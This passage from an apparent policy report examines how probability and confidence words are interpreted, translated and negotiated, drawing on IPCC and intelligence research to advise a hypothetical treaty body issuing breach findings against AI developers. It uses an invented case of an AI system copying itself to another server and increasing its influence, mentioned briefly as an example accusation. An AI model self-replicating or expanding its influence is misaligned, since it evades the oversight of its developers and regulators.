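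Dethier concludes that the IPCC's likelihoods do not measure any single thing. For the warming that humans caused between the late nineteenth century and 2010–2019, one study gave a range of 0.89–1.17°C and another gave 0.92–1.30°C. The first was Bayesian, so its range has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the evidence and the study's starting assumptions. The second used classical statistics, in which "90%" describes how often the method would produce a range containing the true value over many repetitions. The IPCC combined both with a third study into one "likely" range, 0.8–1.3°C. Dethier therefore interprets an IPCC likelihood as only a score for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the best method available.

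That may be good enough for comparing climate studies, but it would be risky in an accusation. Suppose a forensic test for identifying the source of a model's files wrongly matches 5% of unrelated models. If 20 developers were equally plausible sources, and the test always matched the true one, it would also produce about one false match on average (19 × 0.05 = 0.95). The probability that a particular matched developer was the source would be only about 51%, not the 95% that the error rate might suggest. A treaty body should define its likelihoods as the investigators' degrees of belief and report test scores separately.

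### The 2026 proposal and the IPCC's seventh assessment

The IPCC is now writing its seventh assessment, apparently under the same guidance. Its *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop on assessment methods still refers to the 2010 note for confidence statements. Experts reviewed the first draft of the physical science volume between 10 August and 2 October, according to the IPCC's schedule (2026), so any new guidance would reach that volume's authors late.

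*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) makes a proposal for parts of the other two volumes, which cover the impacts of climate change and reducing emissions. It argues that the current framework is hard to apply and often produces confidence statements that rest on expert judgment instead of a repeatable process. Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, is a co-author. For quantitative studies of what climate policies have achieved, the paper proposes that IPCC authors base confidence on systematic reviews, which find and appraise studies under a published protocol. Where no such review exists, it offers intermediate steps.

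The idea comes from medicine, where the GRADE system is used to rate the certainty of a body of evidence, usually by looking for five kinds of weakness. In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx had earlier argued that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in health research. The workshop material describes GRADE as complementary to the IPCC's guidance, though the IPCC has not endorsed that material.

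Investigators of a single incident have no body of studies to review systematically, but they could answer a fixed set of questions in every case. GRADE's five headings adapt fairly easily:

| GRADE heading | Question for a breach finding | Employee case | Log case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could the source be mistaken or dishonest? | Yes, and nobody has checked | Unlikely, as independent copies match |
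| Inconsistency | Do the sources conflict? | Unknown, as there is only one | No |
| Indirectness | Is the evidence about this event? | Yes | Partly, as the odds come from past transfers |
| Imprecision | How wide is the range of probabilities? | 37–93% | 58–72% |
| Publication bias | Could someone be withholding evidence? | Yes, the developer's logs are missing | Unlikely, as the logs are complete |

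The table also shows a weakness in the log case. The 65% depends on the earlier transfers being similar to this one, but they took place between the company's own machines. The developer could challenge that comparison, which would be much harder if the investigators had published only "high confidence".

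## How readers interpret the terms

A published definition of "likely" helps only if readers use it, and many don't because they already have their own meaning for the word. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Psychologists measure these differences by showing people sentences from real reports and asking what probability the writers had in mind.

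### An experiment with IPCC sentences

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested 223 volunteers from a university community in Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one stating that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors intended, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group had no definitions, another had the IPCC's table of definitions and could reopen it at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term in the sentence.

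| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, the typical reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean about one chance in three. A quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70%. The table of definitions helped only slightly. Among volunteers who had it, 6% gave low and high values for "very likely" that both fell within the IPCC's definition, compared with 3% of those who had no definitions.

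Printing the range in the sentence cut the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. Readers also noticed how precise the printed range was. When some of them saw a range only ten percentage points wide for "likely" instead of the IPCC's full range, their own ranges for the word shrank from 32 points to 19. This is another reason to print the investigators' own estimate beside the term, because the standard range would make readers think the investigators know less than they do.

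### Where to put the numbers

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with statements from US intelligence reports and the scale in the US directive. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, had signed up to hear about a larger research project. Each participant saw the statements in one of four formats. The researchers mainly measured how far the range of probabilities a participant gave a term overlapped with the directive's range. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the directive defines it as 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

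| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the directive's range |
|---|---|---|
| No numbers | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the term | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up had little effect, mainly because people ignored them. Only 47% of those with the link ever opened the table, and they did so for about two statements in eight. Diplomats and journalists in a hurry are unlikely to be more diligent than study volunteers, so few of them would consult a glossary at the back of a breach finding.

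The format of a term also affects how readers interpret it. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, readers' interpretations of "likely" moved less towards the middle when the range gave both ends ("66–100%") than when it gave only one (">66%"). The order of word and number matters too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people who read "unlikely", alone or followed by "20% chance", tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)", this tendency disappeared and errors were spread evenly in both directions. A breach has no range of outcomes, so the result may not transfer exactly. But writing "There is a 20% chance (unlikely) that the developer breached the treaty" takes no extra effort and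 seems safer than putting the word first.

A Canadian intelligence unit printed numbers in brackets beside its likelihood terms from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first because they worried that the figures would look like scientific measurements, but they came to accept them. The unit's experience provides little evidence about whether its readers understood the reports better. The bracketed numbers also help only people who read the finding itself, since a headline writer can leave them out.

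### Scales built from readers' own meanings

An organisation could adopt the meanings readers already give its terms instead of teaching them a definition. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tried this with two methods. The more successful one measures how well each probability fits each term. In the intelligence version, 34 Canadian analysts rated how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points, could stand in for "likely" and seven other terms. The researchers averaged the ratings and put the boundary between two neighbouring terms at the probability where the better fit switched from one to the other.

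They then checked the new scale against the judgments of 27 British analysts. On average, 79% fell within the new scale's ranges, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the British scale of the time. For most terms, the British analysts' judgments were closer to the American definitions than to their own organisation's. In the climate version, the researchers built scales from American survey answers and tested them on British and Australian readers. The share of best estimates within range rose from 25–27% under the IPCC's definitions to 41–50% under the new scales, although the paper's text gives slightly lower averages.

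The method is inexpensive, but the resulting scales depend heavily on who answers and how many terms there are. In the climate version, "likely" meant 40–75% by one method and 45–65% by the other, partly because there were only four terms and none meant an even chance. A treaty body using either scale could call a breach "likely" when it thought the accusation was probably false. That would be unacceptable in a finding against a named developer, even if it matched ordinary usage, so "likely" has to start above 50%. Readers' interpretations are still a good guide to where boundaries will cause confusion.

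### Why readers change the meaning

The most common error in these experiments is to read strong terms as closer to 50% than the writers intended. Budescu (2016) reports the same pattern in every national sample of a larger study. This is partly because the IPCC defines its terms more strictly than most people do. The typical estimate for "very likely" was 86% in the Illinois experiment, and the average was 83% among both the Canadian and the British analysts. In medicine it was 84%, according to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. All of these figures fall within the US directive's band of 80–95% but below the IPCC's minimum of 90%. Averages near the ends of the scale also tend to move inwards because someone who misreads "almost certain" can be far too low but only slightly too high.

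Readers' interpretations of "likely" are less predictable. The average estimate was 54% in a 2012 climate experiment and 73% in the one by Wintle and colleagues, whose participants read the word as stronger than the directive defines it. If investigators put the probability of a breach at 65% and published only "likely", readers like those participants would put the developer's chance of innocence at 27% instead of 35%. Readers like those in the 2012 experiment would put it at 46%. A treaty body that relies on the word alone can't know whether most readers will overestimate or underestimate the probability of a breach.

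The severity of an outcome can also change how people read a term. Readers may take "likely" to mean a higher probability when it describes a deadly infection than a cold. This would work against a developer accused of letting a dangerous system copy itself, because the seriousness of the accusation would make the evidence look stronger. But the net effect is uncertain, because writers may also choose their words differently for severe events. Budescu and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Patt and Schrag, which found that writers and readers interpret probability words differently and that severity affects both. Patt and Schrag suspected that the public would therefore underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports.

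Prior beliefs may also affect how readers interpret the terms. A government that already distrusts a developer has a reason to read "likely" as "almost certainly", and the developer's own government has a reason to read it as "unproven". The evidence for such effects is mixed. In the 2012 experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, people's interpretations of climate statements varied with their ideology, party and attitudes to the environment. The 2009 experiment found no consistent link with attitudes to climate change, and Wintle's team found none between political orientation and best estimates for intelligence statements. Most of the Australians in Wintle's study presumably had little at stake in a statement about Afghanistan, whereas the parties to a breach case would have much at stake, so the effect could be considerably larger. Printed numbers would reduce the effect but not remove it,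 because a reader can still take "65%" as "at least 65%" or "at most 65%".

Probability terms also have a direction. "A small probability" draws attention to the chance that something will happen, while "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that it won't. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants in total. People thought there was less scientific consensus about an outcome when it was described with a negative term such as "unlikely" than with a positive one. The IPCC uses negative terms for all its low probabilities. Negative terms also produced more disagreement in Wintle's experiment, where the standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" but 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

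A term's direction can affect decisions even when it doesn't affect the perceived probability. In a medical experiment that Wintle's team describes, almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same probability.

Findings that largely clear a developer are hard to word fairly. If investigators put a breach at 30% and call it "unlikely", readers may conclude that the investigators disagree with each other. A positive phrase, such as "some possibility of a breach", would keep readers' attention on guilt. It is probably fairest to give the probability of both outcomes, in this case a 30% chance that the developer breached the treaty and a 70% chance that it did not.

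### Likelihood and confidence together

The people who write IPCC reports don't read the terms consistently either. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts contributing to the IPCC's sixth assessment. The survey took place in 2018, and 346 experts opened it, though many skipped questions. The experts gave the range of probabilities that best fitted "likely" or "very unlikely" when the term came with high or medium confidence.

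| Combination | Experts' ranges that fell within the IPCC's definition |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The IPCC defines each likelihood term the same way at every confidence level. But with medium confidence, the experts' ranges became wider and both ends moved towards 50%. The experts seem to have treated the confidence level as a reason to discount the probability. If experienced scientists do this, diplomats will probably do it too, and will therefore count doubts about the evidence twice. Kause and colleagues did not test any remedy for this.

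Familiarity with the rules also varied by profession. Among those who answered, 81% of physical scientists used the IPCC's guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with about half of engineers and social scientists. The comparison included only 16 physical scientists, but a treaty body that mixes engineers, lawyers and former inspectors should expect similar differences and train its staff together.

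### Officials and support for action

Critics have long complained that numbers make a guess look scientific, and some also object that this encourages rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this objection in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), using national security officials attending two advanced military education programmes and members of the public recruited online. Participants read about a possible hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of military aid, with probabilities given either in words or as percentages. In one version of the hostage scenario, they read either that it was "likely" or that there was "a 65 percent chance" that the hostages were at the suspected site. They used seven-point scales to rate their support for going ahead and for waiting for more information.

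Contrary to the objection, percentages did not make people more willing to act in any of the three groups tested. Among 1,458 members of the public, percentages lowered support for action by an average of 0.45 points. Among 199 officials who saw only the hostage scenario, support for action fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 208 officials who saw all three scenarios, support for action fell by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily have been due to chance.

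The researchers could not tell whether the cautious participants had thought harder about the risks or disliked acting on numbers. Alternatively, many people may read "likely" as more than 65%, so the percentage gave them a weaker case for action. If the result carries over to findings of a breach, "65%" would produce less support for sanctions than "likely", and accusing governments would have a reason to prefer words. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, because a failed rescue kills people within hours, while a mistaken sanction does a different sort of harm more slowly.

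In a second experiment, the officials made their own estimates of whether 35 statements were true. Most of the statements were factual, such as one about whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages chose more extreme probabilities than those who answered in words, and their error scores were 14% worse. The weakest judges accounted for most of the difference. There was no significant gap among the better half, which suggests that a treaty body could get the benefits of numbers if it selected and trained its investigators well.

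Officials are overconfident in either format, according to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which analyzed 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The error was larger at the top of the scale, so the officials were especially prone to believing false statements, which is the more dangerous mistake when the statement is an accusation. The bias was similar for current facts and forecasts, so it probably applies to judgments about whether a breach occurred. The officials were answering a survey quickly, and a formal investigation should do better. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

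### Applying the results to breach findings

The differences between readers and the benefit of printing numbers in the sentence should carry over to accusations, which none of these experiments tested, because both appeared with climate and intelligence statements. Many of the sentences in the 2009 experiment were also about the past, such as whether humans had caused recent warming, and the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. These words are also familiar in statements about whether a hypothesis is true, though people seldom attach numbers to such statements, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

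Numbers may suit a past event particularly well. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* reports three studies in which people associated numerical probabilities with uncertainty that nobody can change, and words with uncertainty that can still change. Whether a system copied itself last March can no longer change, even if the evidence is unsettled. The studies found only an association, though, and did not measure whether using numbers for such events helps people understand a report.

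The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over, as are the findings on political beliefs and support for action, which depend on what readers stand to gain or lose. Vague rules could also distort how readers interpret the terms. In the 2009 experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways, but the researchers suspected that the vagueness of "the most extreme" had affected how people read "likely". A finding that a system "likely" increased its influence "unduly" could therefore seem stronger than a finding that it "likely" copied itself to a particular server, even if the investigators gave both the same probability.

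A treaty body could measure these effects on its own readers before it had a real case. It could write up an invented breach in two or three formats, send each version to a different group of diplomats, officials and journalists, and ask what probability they thought the investigators meant. Some participants should come from governments friendly to the accused developer and some from its rivals, since comparing their answers would show how much loyalties affect the reading.

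## The same terms in several official languages

An international body would have to publish a breach finding in several languages, usually the UN's six: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The IPCC translates its reports into all of them. The government and newspapers of an accused developer's country will probably read the finding in their own language, where a judgment worded carefully in English could have a different meaning. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a mismatch between the English and Chinese versions is especially likely to cause trouble.

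### The IPCC scale in Chinese

*Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) lists the terms that the IPCC used in the Chinese version of its 2007 report. The last column gives a fairly literal English equivalent of each.

| IPCC term | Probability | Chinese term | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | 几乎确定 (jīhū quèdìng) | Almost certain |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 很可能 (hěn kěnéng) | Very possible or likely |
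| Likely | Above 66% | 可能 (kěnéng) | Possible or likely |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 或许可能 (huòxǔ kěnéng) | Perhaps possible |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 不可能 (bù kěnéng) | Impossible |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 很不可能 (hěn bù kěnéng) | Very unlikely |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% | 几乎不可能 (jīhū bù kěnéng) | Almost impossible |

The IPCC's Chinese term for "unlikely", *bù kěnéng*, was a mistranslation that means "impossible". When Harris and colleagues asked Chinese students what probability it stood for, 51% answered zero. The error also put the scale out of order. Events below 1% were labelled "almost impossible", which leaves slightly more room for doubt than "impossible", so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that they were more probable than an event the IPCC put at 30%. If investigators had used these terms for an accusation they thought 30% likely to be true, Chinese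 readers would have been told that the accusation could not be true.

The Chinese terms in the middle of the scale are too similar. *Kěnéng* covers both "possible" and "likely", and the term for "about as likely as not" is the same word with "perhaps" in front of it. In a 1999 study by Lau and Ranyard, which Harris and colleagues cite, Chinese participants used *kěnéng* for probabilities from 20% to 95%.

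### Chinese and British readers

Harris and colleagues ran two experiments to compare how Chinese and British people understand the scale. The first used first-year psychology students, 110 in London and 84 in the Chinese city of Jinan. The second used people approached in parks in the same cities, 80 in London and 105 in Jinan. Participants saw each term without a definition or a sentence about the climate, and gave the number that best matched it. For the comparison, the researchers replaced the faulty Chinese translation of "unlikely" with a correct one.

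| Result | London students | Jinan students | London park | Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of estimates from 50% | 32 points | 20 points | 24 points | 19 points |
| Participants who put all seven terms in the IPCC's order | 37% | 6% | 20% | 9% |

The typical Chinese estimate for "very likely" was 70% in both experiments, below the IPCC's minimum of 90%. It was 50% for "likely", the same as for "about as likely as not".

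In the invented self-copying case, the investigators' probability of 0.65 is "likely" on the US directive's scale. The typical American reader in the 2009 experiment took that word to mean 67%, but these Chinese readers would take its translation, *kěnéng*, to mean 50%. If the treaty required a breach to be more probable than not, the English version of the finding would appear to meet the standard, but the Chinese version would not. Chinese and American officials could then argue over a difference the investigators never intended.

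Native English speakers aren't a reliable baseline either. In the London park, estimates for the two lowest terms were closer to 50% than those in Jinan. Someone there was overheard planning to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive. The experiments covered only one city in each country, and Harris and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from translation rather than culture.

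### Accounting standards

Accountants have more experience of this problem because their rules attach consequences to probability words. A standard may require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once it is "probable" that the company will have to pay. Suppose accountants who read one language version take the word to mean at least 60%, and those who read another take it to mean at least 75%. A company with a 70% chance of losing its case would then record the loss under the first version but not the second.

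Those figures are invented, but researchers have studied the problem. Davidson and Chrisman examined uncertainty expressions in international and Canadian standards in the 1990s, and Doupnik and Richter made cross-national comparisons in the 2000s. Harris and colleagues conclude from this work that readers' interpretations can differ because of culture as well as translation errors, and a better translation can fix only the errors. If a treaty attached a penalty to the word "likely", it would have the same problem as the accounting rule, except that a government rather than an auditor would dispute the threshold.

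### Seventeen languages

Data from two cities can't show whether the problem is mainly with Chinese. Budescu and three colleagues published a much larger study in 2014, with 25 samples of laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages. Local collaborators translated the questionnaires and checked them by translating them back. The pull towards 50% seen in English-speaking readers appeared in every sample.

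Adding numerical ranges to the terms helped everywhere. According to Fordham University, it doubled the share of interpretations that matched the IPCC's definitions for the most extreme terms. It also brought readers in different countries and languages closer to one another, which matters more for a treaty body than whether any one group matches the definitions exactly. But many people still misread the terms. "It didn't cure the problem but it did help," said Michael Smithson, one of the researchers, in ANU's *Does language impact climate scepticism?*

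Negative terms such as "unlikely" caused extra trouble here too. Smithson attributes this to people often using negatives to soften a harsh statement, as when they call someone "not very kind" instead of "cruel". Readers have to guess whether the writer is being polite. The degree of politeness they expect could well vary between languages, though the study did not isolate that effect.

### Article 33 of the Vienna Convention

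Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties that states have authenticated in two or more languages, meaning that they have formally accepted each text as genuine. All the texts are equally authoritative unless the treaty names, or its parties agree on, one text to prevail if the texts diverge. Interpreters must presume that a term has the same meaning in every version. If the meanings turn out to differ, interpreters reconcile the versions in light of the treaty's object and purpose, as the Law Council of Australia explains in *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law*.

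Tribunals don't always work this way. According to a commentary on *Article 37* of the UN Watercourses Convention, which gives six languages equal authority, tribunals often favour the clearest text or the one in the language they know best. The World Trade Organization's agreements are authentic in English, French and Spanish, but Condon's *Plurilingual Interpretation in WTO Panel and Appellate Body Reports* finds that WTO practice "diverges significantly" from Article 33.

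Article 33 of the Vienna Convention would not automatically govern a breach finding. The convention applies to treaties between states, which it defines as written international agreements (UNIDO, *Vienna Convention on law of treaties*, 2010). A finding is a statement by one body, and the accused government may reject it. The AI treaty or the body's own rules would therefore have to specify which language version is authoritative.

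Applying Article 33 to the findings by analogy would help only a little. An interpreter would have to presume that "likely" and *kěnéng* mean the same thing, although readers assign them probabilities many percentage points apart. If the presumption failed, the interpreter would turn to the treaty's purpose, but that wouldn't show whether the investigators meant 50% or 67%. A better solution is to print the whole scale, with its numbers, in an annex to the treaty. Article 33 would then apply to the scale itself, and the numbers would be the same in all six languages.

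### "Highly likely" and the Salisbury poisoning

An accusation qualified by a likelihood term can cause problems abroad even when it is translated correctly. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Eight days later the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that it was "highly likely that Russia was responsible" (*PM Commons statement on Salisbury incident*, 2018). She gave four grounds: government scientists had identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Russia; Russia had made it before and could still do so; Russia had a record of state-sponsored assassinations; and the British government believed that Russia saw some defectors as legitimate targets.

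May did not say what probability "highly likely" stood for. In the current British yardstick it means about 80–90%. It was also unclear what was highly likely, because May then gave two plausible explanations. Either the Russian state had carried out the attack, or it had lost control of the nerve agent and someone else had used it. If she had given a separate probability for each, readers would have known how strongly the evidence supported an order from Moscow.

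That evening the Russian Foreign Ministry began to mock the phrase on Twitter. It posted a video of snow in Britain with the caption "#HighlyLikelyRussia casted snow on Britain", and spelled the English words in Cyrillic for its Russian readers. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018) counted fewer than 1,000 tweets with the hashtag after about fourteen hours, and found that mainly existing Kremlin supporters were sharing the ministry's English post.

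Two days after the first statement, the British government stopped qualifying its finding. May told Parliament in *PM Commons Statement on Salisbury incident response* (2018) that there was "no alternative conclusion" except that the Russian state was culpable, and that Britain would expel 23 Russian diplomats. She announced no new evidence about the poison or who had used it. Her stated reason for the change was that Russia had offered no credible explanation and had responded with "sarcasm, contempt and defiance".

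Russian officials kept using the original phrase, "highly likely", anyway. In June, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told a British interviewer that it was impossible to discuss intelligently "something which is based on 'highly likely'". He was answering a question about interference in American elections, but he also applied the complaint to Salisbury, Brexit and the shooting down of flight MH17. TASS's *Lavrov compares West’s accusations against Russia to logic of Lewis Carroll’s Queen* (2018) reports that he likened the accusations to the logic of the Queen in *Alice in Wonderland*, who wants the sentence before the verdict. The phrase had become a label for any Western accusation that Russia considered unproven. A Russian government-sponsored foundation used the slogan "Highly Likely Welcome Back, or Time to Go Home" in a campaign to bring students home from abroad.

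Euromaidan Press' *Defensive disinformation* (2019) suggests that the campaign relied on audiences not knowing how much certainty the phrase expresses in intelligence reports, or how fond the British are of understatement. The article comes from a Ukrainian outlet and is openly hostile to the Russian government, so its account of Russian motives should be read with some caution. But its explanation fits the way officials used the phrase, which they left in English to sound foreign and evasive. A better Russian translation would therefore not have prevented the mockery.

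This does not show that Britain should have started with a flat accusation. Russia was already rejecting the charge on other grounds, and Euromaidan Press cites a King's College London study that counted 138 separate and contradictory narratives about the poisoning in two Russian state outlets. Lavrov's remark also came more than three months after May had dropped the hedge. A determined government will probably reject a binary verdict just as firmly, but a graded finding gives it an admission of doubt to quote. A phrase with no number is particularly easy to quote. "80–90%" would have been less effective as a slogan, although officials could still have asked about the other 10–20%.

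Lavrov's demand for a verdict before a sentence is harder to dismiss, despite Russia's obvious interest in making it. Britain went from "highly likely" to expulsions in two days, without a ruling from a court or other independent body in between. An accused AI developer's government would surely object in the same way if sanctions followed directly from a graded statement.

### Numbers, back-translation, glossaries and a controlling text

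The simplest remedy is to print the investigators' probability in every language version. Budescu recommends printing ranges beside the IPCC's terms partly because this would help communication across languages. Readers can also use the numbers to spot a translator's mistake. A Chinese reader who saw "impossible (30%)" would know that something had gone wrong. Harris and colleagues call numbers "an unambiguous common currency" between governments. That claim is too strong, given Smithson's results, but no other remedy has as much evidence behind it.

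In back-translation, a second translator who hasn't seen the original turns the translated text back into English. This takes little work and would probably have caught *bù kěnéng*, which would have come back as "impossible". It is less useful for *kěnéng*, because a translator could reasonably turn that into "likely", and the term would then pass the check even though readers place it at 50%.

Testing a multilingual glossary on readers would catch that problem. The treaty body would fix the probability bands first, then ask native speakers of each language what numbers they attach to candidate terms. It would keep only terms that most people place inside the right band and in the right order. Some languages may not have enough such terms. Chinese speakers in Lau and Ranyard's study produced fewer probability expressions than English speakers, so seven distinct Chinese terms might not exist.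 In that case, the translators should use the number alone for some bands instead of inventing a phrase.

The body could also name one language version as the controlling text, as Article 33 allows for treaties. This would settle legal disputes about the wording, but it wouldn't change what readers of the other five versions believe. If the controlling text were in English, an accused government could complain that it was being judged in its rival's language. It would be fairer for the rules to provide that if a term and its printed probability differ in any version, the probability prevails.

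These measures help little with confidence levels, because a translator looking for an equivalent of "medium confidence" has no percentage as a guide. Neither the Chinese–British comparison nor the 2014 study tested confidence terms, so the treaty body should include them in its glossary tests. It could also print the reasons for each rating in every language, since "one witness, whose story nobody has checked" is much easier to translate accurately than "low confidence".

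## Government negotiation of confidence wording

In the IPCC, governments can change a likelihood term before publication, because they have to agree to every sentence of the summary that most people read. A treaty body might copy this procedure, which governments have used for over thirty years. It would be harder to use for a breach finding than for climate science, because the accused developer's government would normally be among those approving the text.

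### The approval session

Each IPCC working group produces a report of more than 1,000 pages and a summary for policymakers of about 30. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments "accept" the chapters as a whole, without discussing each line, but "approve" the summary line by line:

1. The working group's co-chairs and a team of chapter authors draft the summary, and experts and governments comment on it.
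2. Governments comment in writing on a later draft, and the authors revise it again.
3. Delegates meet for about a week. A chair puts each sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors judge whether the chapters support them.
4. If a few delegations remain unsatisfied, they talk to the authors in a "huddle", often at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.
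5. A sentence passes when nobody objects any longer. If the disagreement persists, the session can record it in a footnote or in the minutes, or delete the sentence.

Governments can reword sentences in an IPCC summary, ask for more findings from the chapters, or hold out until a sentence is deleted. They can't add a claim that contradicts the chapters, because approval means that the summary is consistent with them. The authors' power to refuse a change is partly a convention, since the written rule is only that the session "should" consult them about consistency. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that the IPCC would expose itself to severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 report, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates soon became more cooperative.

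The chapters of an IPCC report are better protected from government rewording than the summary. After governments accept the chapters, authors may make only minor editorial changes and changes needed for consistency with the summary, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). They must list the consistency changes in writing. This exception could cause trouble in a breach case, because investigators might have to soften the detailed report to match a summary that governments had softened.

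Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, found that the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the interventions in the three working group sessions of the latest assessment. Many countries send a single delegate, who can't attend a contact group and the main session at once. A small country would have trouble defending itself in such a meeting if its developer were accused of breaching the prohibition.

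### "Very likely" in Paris, 2007

In 2001 the IPCC found it "likely" that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the recent warming. The 2007 report raised this to "very likely", which changed the stated probability from above 66% to above 90%. When delegates discussed the sentence in Paris, China and Saudi Arabia suggested "likely" or "increasingly" very likely, the second of which the IPCC's scale did not define. Fourteen governments and the report's authors opposed them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 January* (2007). The American delegation urged the others not to redo the underlying assessment, and Belgium reminded them that the summary was "for" policymakers and not "by" them.

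The session kept "very likely" and in return added a footnote stating that "consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies", which is true of any scientific finding.

A less famous finding was removed altogether. The draft stated that the warming influence of human activity was "likely" to be at least five times that of changes in the sun. The best estimates differed by a factor of about thirteen, but the draft used five to allow for error. China and Saudi Arabia wanted the comparison deleted, while Britain, France, Germany and others wanted to keep it. A contact group failed to settle the matter, and late on the last night the co-chair, Susan Solomon, proposed removing the text, and everyone agreed.

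Germany pressed to raise the stated likelihood of a large, abrupt change in ocean circulation from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", because many studies had left out meltwater from Greenland. The authors kept "very unlikely" because they put the chance well below one in ten.

The evidence for this is good because it comes from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service whose writers attend the sessions, and its account names the governments on each side. The account is only a summary, so it doesn't show how long each side held out or what they said in private.

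### "Very high confidence" in Brussels, 2007

Two months later, delegates met in Brussels to approve the summary on the impacts of climate change. The draft stated with "very high confidence" that regional climate change was affecting many natural systems. Confidence levels still had numerical meanings then, and "very high confidence" was one step above "high confidence" and meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct.

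China insisted on striking the word "very", according to The Daily Illini's *Climate report predicts poorest will suffer most from global warming changes* (2007). Three authors refused, and the deadlock lasted for hours. *Scientists*, an Associated Press report on Fox News, says that China and Saudi Arabia wanted the lower confidence level and seemed about to win. Cynthia Rosenzweig, a NASA scientist, then filed a formal protest and left the building, but later returned. The United States brokered a compromise that avoided any mention of confidence.

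| Text | Confidence level for the main finding |
|---|---|
| Authors' draft | Very high |
| China and Saudi Arabia's proposal, as the Associated Press reported it | High |
| Approved summary | None |
| Underlying chapter | Very high |

The main finding in the IPCC (2007) summary, which begins "Observational evidence from all continents and most oceans shows", has no confidence level. More specific findings below it kept theirs, such as "very high confidence" that warming was strongly affecting living things on land. The chapter, also published by the IPCC (2007), still gives "very high confidence" for the overall finding. A careful reader could find the authors' confidence level there, but most people read only the summary.

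Oddly, without a confidence level the sentence reads like a plain statement of fact. Climate scientists lost little, since they were already more than 90% sure. But if a treaty body removed the likelihood term from "It is likely (65%) that the developer breached the treaty", it would turn a moderately strong suspicion into an unqualified accusation. The body would be more likely to drop the whole sentence.

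This dispute is less well documented than the one in Paris. The approved text and the chapter are official, but the draft comes from a side-by-side comparison hosted by DeSmog, a campaigning website. The Associated Press reporter watched only the last three and a half hours of the session and relied on interviews for the rest. According to a Reuters report, Mail & Guardian's *UN experts near deal on climate warning* (2007), China asked for no mention of confidence. In that case, the final text would be China's own proposal and hardly a compromise. Both accounts could be right if they describe different times of the night.

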